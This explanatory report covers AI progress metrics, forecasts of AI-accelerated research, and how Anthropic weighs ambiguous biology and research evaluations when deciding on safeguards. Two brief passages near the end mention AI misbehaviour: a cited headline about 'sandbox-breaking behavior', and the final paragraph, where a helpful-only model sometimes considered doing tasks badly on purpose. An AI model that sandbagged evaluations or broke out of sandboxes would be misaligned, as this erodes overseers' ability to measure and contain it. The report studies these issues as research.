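METR has also tried measuring in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an AI system would get equal improvements for the same money. The AI system is the better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people in the contest spend about $2,500 to make training 1% faster, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The scale has no maximum score,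 but the estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, and a single contest covers little of what AI systems might do.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and may not include the same models, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress is accelerating. Both suggest that broad progress has stayed fairly close to its recent trend.

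By Naam's rule of thumb, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to METR's 80% horizon doubling about every 130 days, and a gain of 16.4 points a year to it doubling about every 110 days. Both figures are close to METR's recent doubling times, which is mildly reassuring. But the two measures are not independent, because many of the same strengths in programming and reasoning raise both.

AI models' hacking ability has grown faster than its earlier trend. In May 2026, AISI reported that the newest models it had tested, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were above the trend on its cyber tasks. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, was doubling about every 4.2 months. AISI has few very long cyber tasks, so it can be more confident that the models exceeded the trend than about how far they exceeded it.

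A broad index can stay near its trend while cyber results rise above theirs, because an average can rise steadily even when one of its parts rises quickly. People who care about safety should look at both, since an index of general ability might not show a jump in the specific ability they fear.

Another estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unpublished information about Anthropic's models. Its main result, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

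Part of the difference may come from models that outsiders can't see. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. When METR included newer internal models, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Trends in public models can therefore lag behind what companies already have.

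There are also reasons to doubt that AI in general has sped up this much. Naam notes that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors during part of the period, and a company that is catching up improves faster than the best models do. METR warned that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed these possibilities.

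### Slower in real work, but still improving

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real work. From data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026, he estimates that their AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the task length for 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

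These data are better than benchmarks for judging how useful the agents are to those companies, but harder to use for measuring progress because the tasks change. OpenAI warned that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved. If people give better agents harder or vaguer tasks, the success rate will understate the improvement. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools, so his 16 minutes depends partly on his own assumptions.

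Even these less impressive data show substantial progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents were much more useful in October than in March, although a horizon of a working week on METR's tasks doesn't mean that an agent can do half of a researcher's week-long projects.

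Progress can therefore be clear even when its speed is uncertain. METR's interval for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, runs from about 2 to 7 minutes, and its interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end of the newer model's interval is more than 40 times the high end of the older model's. Marcus, too, accepts that Mythos Preview is much better at coding than earlier models. He and Naam question how far these gains extend to other work and how long they will continue.

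## How do gaps in measurement affect forecasts?

Forecasts of when AI systems will reach some ability, or cause some event, depend on measurements of three things, all of which forecasters disagree about: the starting level, the rate of improvement, and the link between the test score and the event people care about.

If an ability doubles at a steady rate and the starting estimate is half the true value, the forecast will be late by one doubling time, whether the event is one year away or ten. A mistake about the rate causes a larger error the further away the event is. Ten doublings take about 2.4 years at METR's fastest estimate (89 days per doubling) and 5.4 years at its slowest (196 days). A mistake about how test results relate to the event can cause an error of any size, because the event may depend on something the test doesn't measure.

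Forecasters can disagree about what test scores imply even when they accept the same scores. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good prediction records) what would follow from several hypothetical test results. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

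High scores have also had little visible effect on most businesses so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters. According to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter.

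That set had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's post. A score of 14% would mean solving about two of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. If we treat the 15 as a random sample, five successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but we can't tell from such a small test how badly they underestimated the underlying ability.

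The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon also looked too low within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The longest horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

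Part of this error came from the starting level. Anthropic published its safety document for Mythos Preview in April, while METR's chart still showed 1.5 hours, so the chart was behind the best existing model. The growth rate was probably too low as well. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is one doubling about every 216 days, slower than even METR's estimate from data going back to 2019.

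Older forecasts also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had seen a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. In an earlier study, forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

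Specialists have been surprised too. Zvi notes that METR's team did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

These failures are a good reason to expect the next benchmark score to beat the median forecast. They are weaker evidence about AI's effects on jobs, accidents or economic growth. Developers work hard to raise benchmark scores, and a forecaster could underestimate the scores and still overestimate those effects.

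### Why long-range dates differ

The same panel gave much later dates for broader abilities. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

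The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that AGI does arrive this century gives only about a 40% chance overall. Their 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate questions, but quoting 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is more likely than not leaves out the condition.

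Some people closer to AI development expect dramatic changes much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Zvi thinks that naively extrapolating METR's November findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones by themselves, less than a year away. He also says progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that obstacles could appear.

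These forecasts are about different events, so 2028 and 2050 don't necessarily conflict. A system might be able to design its successor but still do worse than a good lawyer or teacher at their work. Forecasters who don't expect research ability to spread quickly to other work may put the two dates decades apart.

Forecasts of the pace also differ. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster chose 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the chart showed 1.5 hours, about 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even at METR's slowest rate, a model would reach eight hours by August 2027. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow down or did not trust the trend.

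Medians also don't show how much individual forecasters differ. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who run the panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the forecasts still fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

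If AI helps to build better AI, the rate of progress measured today may underestimate next year's. Companies have published figures on how much they use AI for this. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of its merged code and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, a share it estimated with its own models. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a roughly eightfold increase in the code Anthropic's engineers merged per person per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of OpenAI's research computing used for internal coding assistance.

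These figures measure how much work AI systems do, but not how much they speed up research. If writing code used to take a tenth of a researcher's week, an AI system that wrote all of it instantly would save that tenth. The gain could be smaller if someone has to check the code, or larger if faster coding makes new kinds of experiment possible.

When Anthropic measured its own pace of progress in September, it found no sustained doubling. Zvi notes that the company's safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, from about the same time, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

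METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. We can't tell from the data whether the pace has doubled, because 2 is well inside that interval. The estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The 1.4 estimate is consistent with Naam's point that Anthropic was partly catching up.

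Evidence that progress has sped up doesn't show why. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Infobae reports that METR considered this share very uncertain. On that estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase from a baseline pace of 1 to 1.9.

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the whole job would take about 54% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times.

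### From more code to more software

Studies of ordinary software development show how a large gain at one stage can shrink by the end of the process. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The company counted pull requests (proposed changes to its shared code), which rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

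He and colleagues attribute less than that to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and removed company-wide trends by using developers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times. They suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry, because this company gave its developers unlimited access to the tools and encouraged them to experiment.

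The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to reach the target. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The study did not measure how valuable the extra code was.

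Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They measured the combined effect of three generations of AI tools at successive stages of production:

| Measure of output | Increase with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

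They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. They think this is because people still do some of the steps between writing code and releasing a product, and AI can't easily replace them there.

Both studies looked at ordinary software, so their figures don't transfer directly to AI research. Still, a company could choose to report a large effect by counting commits or a small one by counting releases. In AI research, the closest thing to a release is a more capable model, so METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is more relevant than the share of code that Claude writes.

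### Comparing people with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure AI's effect on work is to assign its use at random. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had helped, and on average they overestimated how much time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

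This result is now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The newly recruited developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

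By then, developers' reluctance to work without AI had undermined the experiment. Some refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the one it measured. A lower pay rate may also have kept people away, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

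*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* is an outside attempt to estimate how much these missing cases matter. Even with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, the estimated overall speed-up was about 20%.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. One likely reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra jobs they would not otherwise have thought worth the time, such as building a nice dashboard. Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial was finding a slowdown.

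METR's staff, who knew about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made them more realistic, but it may also have made them too sceptical.

Comparing two AI models is easier than comparing work with and without AI, since nobody has to go without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, no one could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But the pilot used only one task, with an easily measured result, and much research is less clearly defined.

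### How strong is the feedback?

Even if AI speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating. Better models help researchers find better methods, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would be strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

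They multiply three quantities. The first is how much additional research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. The second is how much research effort grows when models become more capable. The third is how much more capable models become when efficiency improves. If the product is greater than one, each improvement leads to a larger one.

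Using existing data, they set the first quantity at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second then has to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra index point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Engineers in an Anthropic survey reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement would eventually lead to about 0.56 of a further point, then 0.32, and so on, so the effect would fade.

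Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and small changes to its inputs can reverse the answer. They cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. If we use that estimate instead of threefold and change nothing else, the threshold falls below 8%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, in line with the higher answers in METR's survey, productivity would have risen by only about 4% per point, too little at either rate of efficiency improvement.

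They also think the effect per point has been rising, so an average over the past two years may understate it for the newest models. METR's pilot suggests a way to check. If its one task represented all research, a 1.8-fold gain would reach the 15% threshold only if Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 were no more than about four index points apart. Overall research productivity probably rises less than people's productivity on a single task, because it also depends on computing power.

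The pace of progress alone isn't enough to tell whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model in which improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when a "reproduction number" is greater than one, much as infections do in an epidemic. Such growth can start before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be fast while the number is below one, for example because companies are spending more.

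### Which disagreements could better data settle?

Some of these disagreements are about numbers that AI companies already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues would like the companies to publish how much computing power they use to train recent models, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI assistants. They found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI assistants. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much each improvement in models adds to research productivity. With these data, researchers could tell whether the threshold is closer to 8% or 15%, and whether AI's real effect is above it.

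Other disagreements are about mechanisms, such as whether better methods can replace computing power. Measurements of today's research may not resolve them. If finding and using new methods requires ever larger experiments, a shortage of chips could stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, however capable the AI systems are. Companies could test part of this by randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and computing power, but that would be expensive, and the results might not apply to teams made up mostly of AI systems.

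It is also unclear how long the gains will last. AI may first improve the parts of training where success is easy to check, and some of those have a natural limit. For example, software that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can at most double its efficiency. Progress could then speed up for a while and stall until AI also improves the harder parts. METR saw no sign of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and said it was not confident in its conclusion.

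People also disagree about whether progress in AI research will carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in easily checked work such as software and mathematics. The acceleration could stay in those fields, or a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way of learning that works almost anywhere. Two forecasters who agree on every current measurement could therefore still give very different dates for AGI.

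## How do companies decide when tests give no clear answer?

Several AI companies have published rules that require them to protect a model with stated safeguards if it reaches a stated threshold of dangerous capability. They use tests to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. In biology, the results are often unclear, and the company still has to decide whether to apply the safeguards.

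### How an if-then policy works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. A model needs Level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. These safeguards include classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

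In a post introducing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would force it to build safeguards in time and lead competitors to adopt similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. An advance commitment also makes it harder for staff to explain away a bad result, which they have good reason to do when they have just finished a model and rivals are releasing theirs.

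Someone still has to decide which test score counts as reaching the threshold. For some tests, Anthropic sets two marks. A score below the lower mark suggests the model is not dangerous enough to need the safeguards, and a score above the upper mark suggests it is. A score between them means Anthropic needs more evidence.

### A result just under the line

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get Level 3 safeguards. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an uplift trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

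The control group scored 25% on average (± 13 points), and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% (± 13 points), a 2.53-fold improvement. Taken literally, this result met Anthropic's standard for acceptable risk, which it had set at an improvement of 2.8-fold or less. Anthropic had also decided that an improvement of fivefold or more would create significant additional risk.

Anthropic thought the result was too close to the 2.8-fold threshold to rely on, and the arithmetic supports this. The improvement would have been exactly 2.8-fold if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%. In a group of 8 to 10, one person scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much. Combining opposite ends of the two groups' error ranges gives an improvement as low as 1.3-fold or as high as 6.3-fold, though both averages are unlikely to be that far off at once.

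The upper mark, a fivefold improvement, was also impossible to reach in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have been only a fourfold improvement. The trial could reassure Anthropic or leave it unsure, but by that measure it could not show that the model was dangerous.

Other tests of Opus 4 pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Result for Opus 4 |
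|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% reassuring, above 80% concerning | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Concerning at the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as an older model already was |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Concerning if the model beats experts on more than 80% | Beat experts on 17 (52%) |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | Concerning if a usable design evades several screening methods | Usable designs or evasion, never both |

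Deloitte's specialists also found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In the uplift trial, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision, after one internal team had written a report on the evidence and another had criticised it. They added the Level 3 safeguards as a precaution because they could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, though they did not conclude that it had.

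The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, kept the weaker Level 2 safeguards. Its uplift was 1.70-fold, well below the 2.8-fold mark. But it scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, between Anthropic's marks. The results therefore gave no clear answer for Sonnet 4 either, and Anthropic had to weigh the tests against one another.

### From a written plan to a laboratory

Someone with a good written plan may still fail because they can't keep cells alive. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are a weak substitute for real attempts, and that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

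The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used harmless materials but required skills similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six people, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

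The main outcome was whether participants finished all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

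The trial was uninformative on this point because the tasks were harder than expected. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the rates Hong and colleagues actually observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a failure to find an effect of that size is weak evidence that none exists.

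The partial results were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had higher completion rates on 21. With AI, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

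The top of that range is just below the 2.8-fold mark Anthropic used for Opus 4, but this doesn't mean the models passed Anthropic's test, because that mark applied to scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured how often people completed physical tasks. They also warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Many participants made limited use of the AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

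On computer-based tasks, the effect was much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert results. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

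The two studies can both be right, because knowing what to do and managing to do it are different abilities. But a company that looked only at Zhang and colleagues' result would be much more worried than one that looked only at the laboratory trial. Both studies used models from 2025, so neither shows how much a novice would gain from the models available in late 2026.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

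In February 2026, six days after Hong and colleagues' paper, Anthropic published the third version of its policy. The company said the old version had led it to build better classifiers, and that adding the Level 3 safeguards had proved affordable. But it said the policy's thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected.

Biology was its main example of what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not strong evidence of high risk either. Longer studies could help, but stronger models tended to appear before the studies were finished. This happened with the laboratory trial, which ended in August 2025 but whose results appeared after Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

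Anthropic could handle the ambiguity internally by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure. Persuading others was much harder. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could use that as evidence to urge governments and competitors to act, but "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for restricting a whole industry.

The company also justified the change by saying that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in AI safety, and that one company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for more capable models. To support the second reason, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

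The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report explaining how its models' abilities, their possible misuses and its safeguards fit together. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

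Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new version also dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. This freedom is weaker than a pledge because a company under competitive pressure can choose not to pause.

Ambiguous test results are a good reason to replace a sharp threshold with a fuller account of the evidence. They are a weaker reason to relax what happens when safeguards are missing, because a company can know that it lacks a particular safeguard even if it is unsure whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic's other two reasons better explain why it relaxed those consequences.

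### Known weapons and new ones

By mid-2026, Anthropic was no longer trying to show that its best models were below the threshold for known weapons. It had moved on to asking whether a model could help create new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes the two thresholds:

- A model reaches the known-weapons threshold (CB-1) if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
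- A model reaches the novel-weapons threshold (CB-2) if it can replace the rare world-class specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5 had reached the known-weapons threshold, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the novel-weapons threshold, though this was a "much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The model was poor at coming up with original ideas and recovering from serious mistakes, but it could probably still speed up an expert team and improve the team's chances of success.

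The most worrying evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

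Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but there were only six teams. If the ranking were pure chance, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five. The 72.5-day figure was also an estimate, because no team did the work without AI.

Anthropic added safeguards even though it had judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold. The general public got Fable 5, which has the same weights but uses extra classifiers to block advanced biology research. Only vetted users could get the model without the extra classifiers.

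Anthropic (2026) also reports in its log of policy changes that it revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 results, to match the danger more closely. In 2025, the comparable threshold was the ability to substantially help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources. In its June document, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without safeguards can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the 2025 definition. The new wording may well be better, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much of the verdict was due to the model and how much to the change of definition.

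In July, Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the first threshold but not the second. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty", and about Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the second threshold.

The November verdict on Mythos 5.2 was no different. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi agrees with it but thinks that such decisions ultimately depend on "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. The data included a research exercise in which graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi wants Anthropic to say what result would have put the model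 over the threshold. Without that, nobody can check whether the company would recognise a dangerous model or keep finding each new model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

### When staff judgement replaces saturated tests

The same difficulty arose with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which covers models that could replace human researchers or greatly speed up their work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, Ryan Greenblatt objected that most of the company's tests in this area were saturated and that its verdict therefore depended largely on a survey of its own staff.

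Anthropic would have been concerned if most of the staff surveyed had thought the model could do a junior researcher's job, or if most had thought it made them at least three times as productive. Greenblatt thought this threshold was far too high. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff believed the model could replace a junior researcher, that would be substantial evidence that it could. Under the majority rule, 9 out of 20 people could believe this without causing concern.

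Greenblatt also noted that most of the hacking tests were saturated and that Anthropic had not named a threshold for them. In biology, the company relied mainly on a written uplift trial, whose result was very close to the threshold. He agreed with Anthropic's verdicts but said he would have been much less sure from the published evidence alone. His confidence came from other sources, such as METR's time horizons and the assumption that the new model was not a huge leap from the previous one.

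He suggested longer and harder research tasks, a survey with published questions, at least a week or two for staff to try the model first, and more outside review of the biology results. He also said it would be fairly reasonable for a company to admit that it could not evaluate a model well and was making its best guess. His main complaint was that the published evidence gave much less assurance than a reader might assume.

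In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the AI research threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. Zvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the first model covered by this promise, but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

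In June, Anthropic gave another reason for spending less effort on determining whether a model officially counts as dangerous. The answer matters less if the safeguards for a dangerous model are already in place. This is sensible for known biological weapons, since Anthropic uses the safeguards either way. It is less convincing when the answer would require the company to do something it is not already doing.

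The disagreement over AI research continued in November. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the overall pace of AI progress, which is its threshold. Zvi objects that Anthropic can't be confident of this, given METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. That estimate was for a newer internal model and included some speed-up that AI did not cause, so Anthropic may still be right. But in its biology decisions, Anthropic treated this kind of uncertainty as a reason to act as though a model had reached the threshold.

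### Testing with and without safeguards

Anthropic usually measures what a model can do by testing a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The company has to test the released version, with its safeguards on, to find out whether the public is protected. A good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. If a model is dangerous but well guarded, the risk depends on whether anyone can get around the classifiers or steal the weights.

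Safeguards also complicate comparisons between models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. With the safeguards on, refusals could have lowered Opus 5.5's score. Fable 5.2 is even harder to test because it passes blocked biology requests to the older Opus 5, so a biology test of Fable 5.2 would partly measure Opus 5.

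The helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which had its safety training removed, still sometimes considered refusing dangerous biology tasks or doing them badly on purpose. Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

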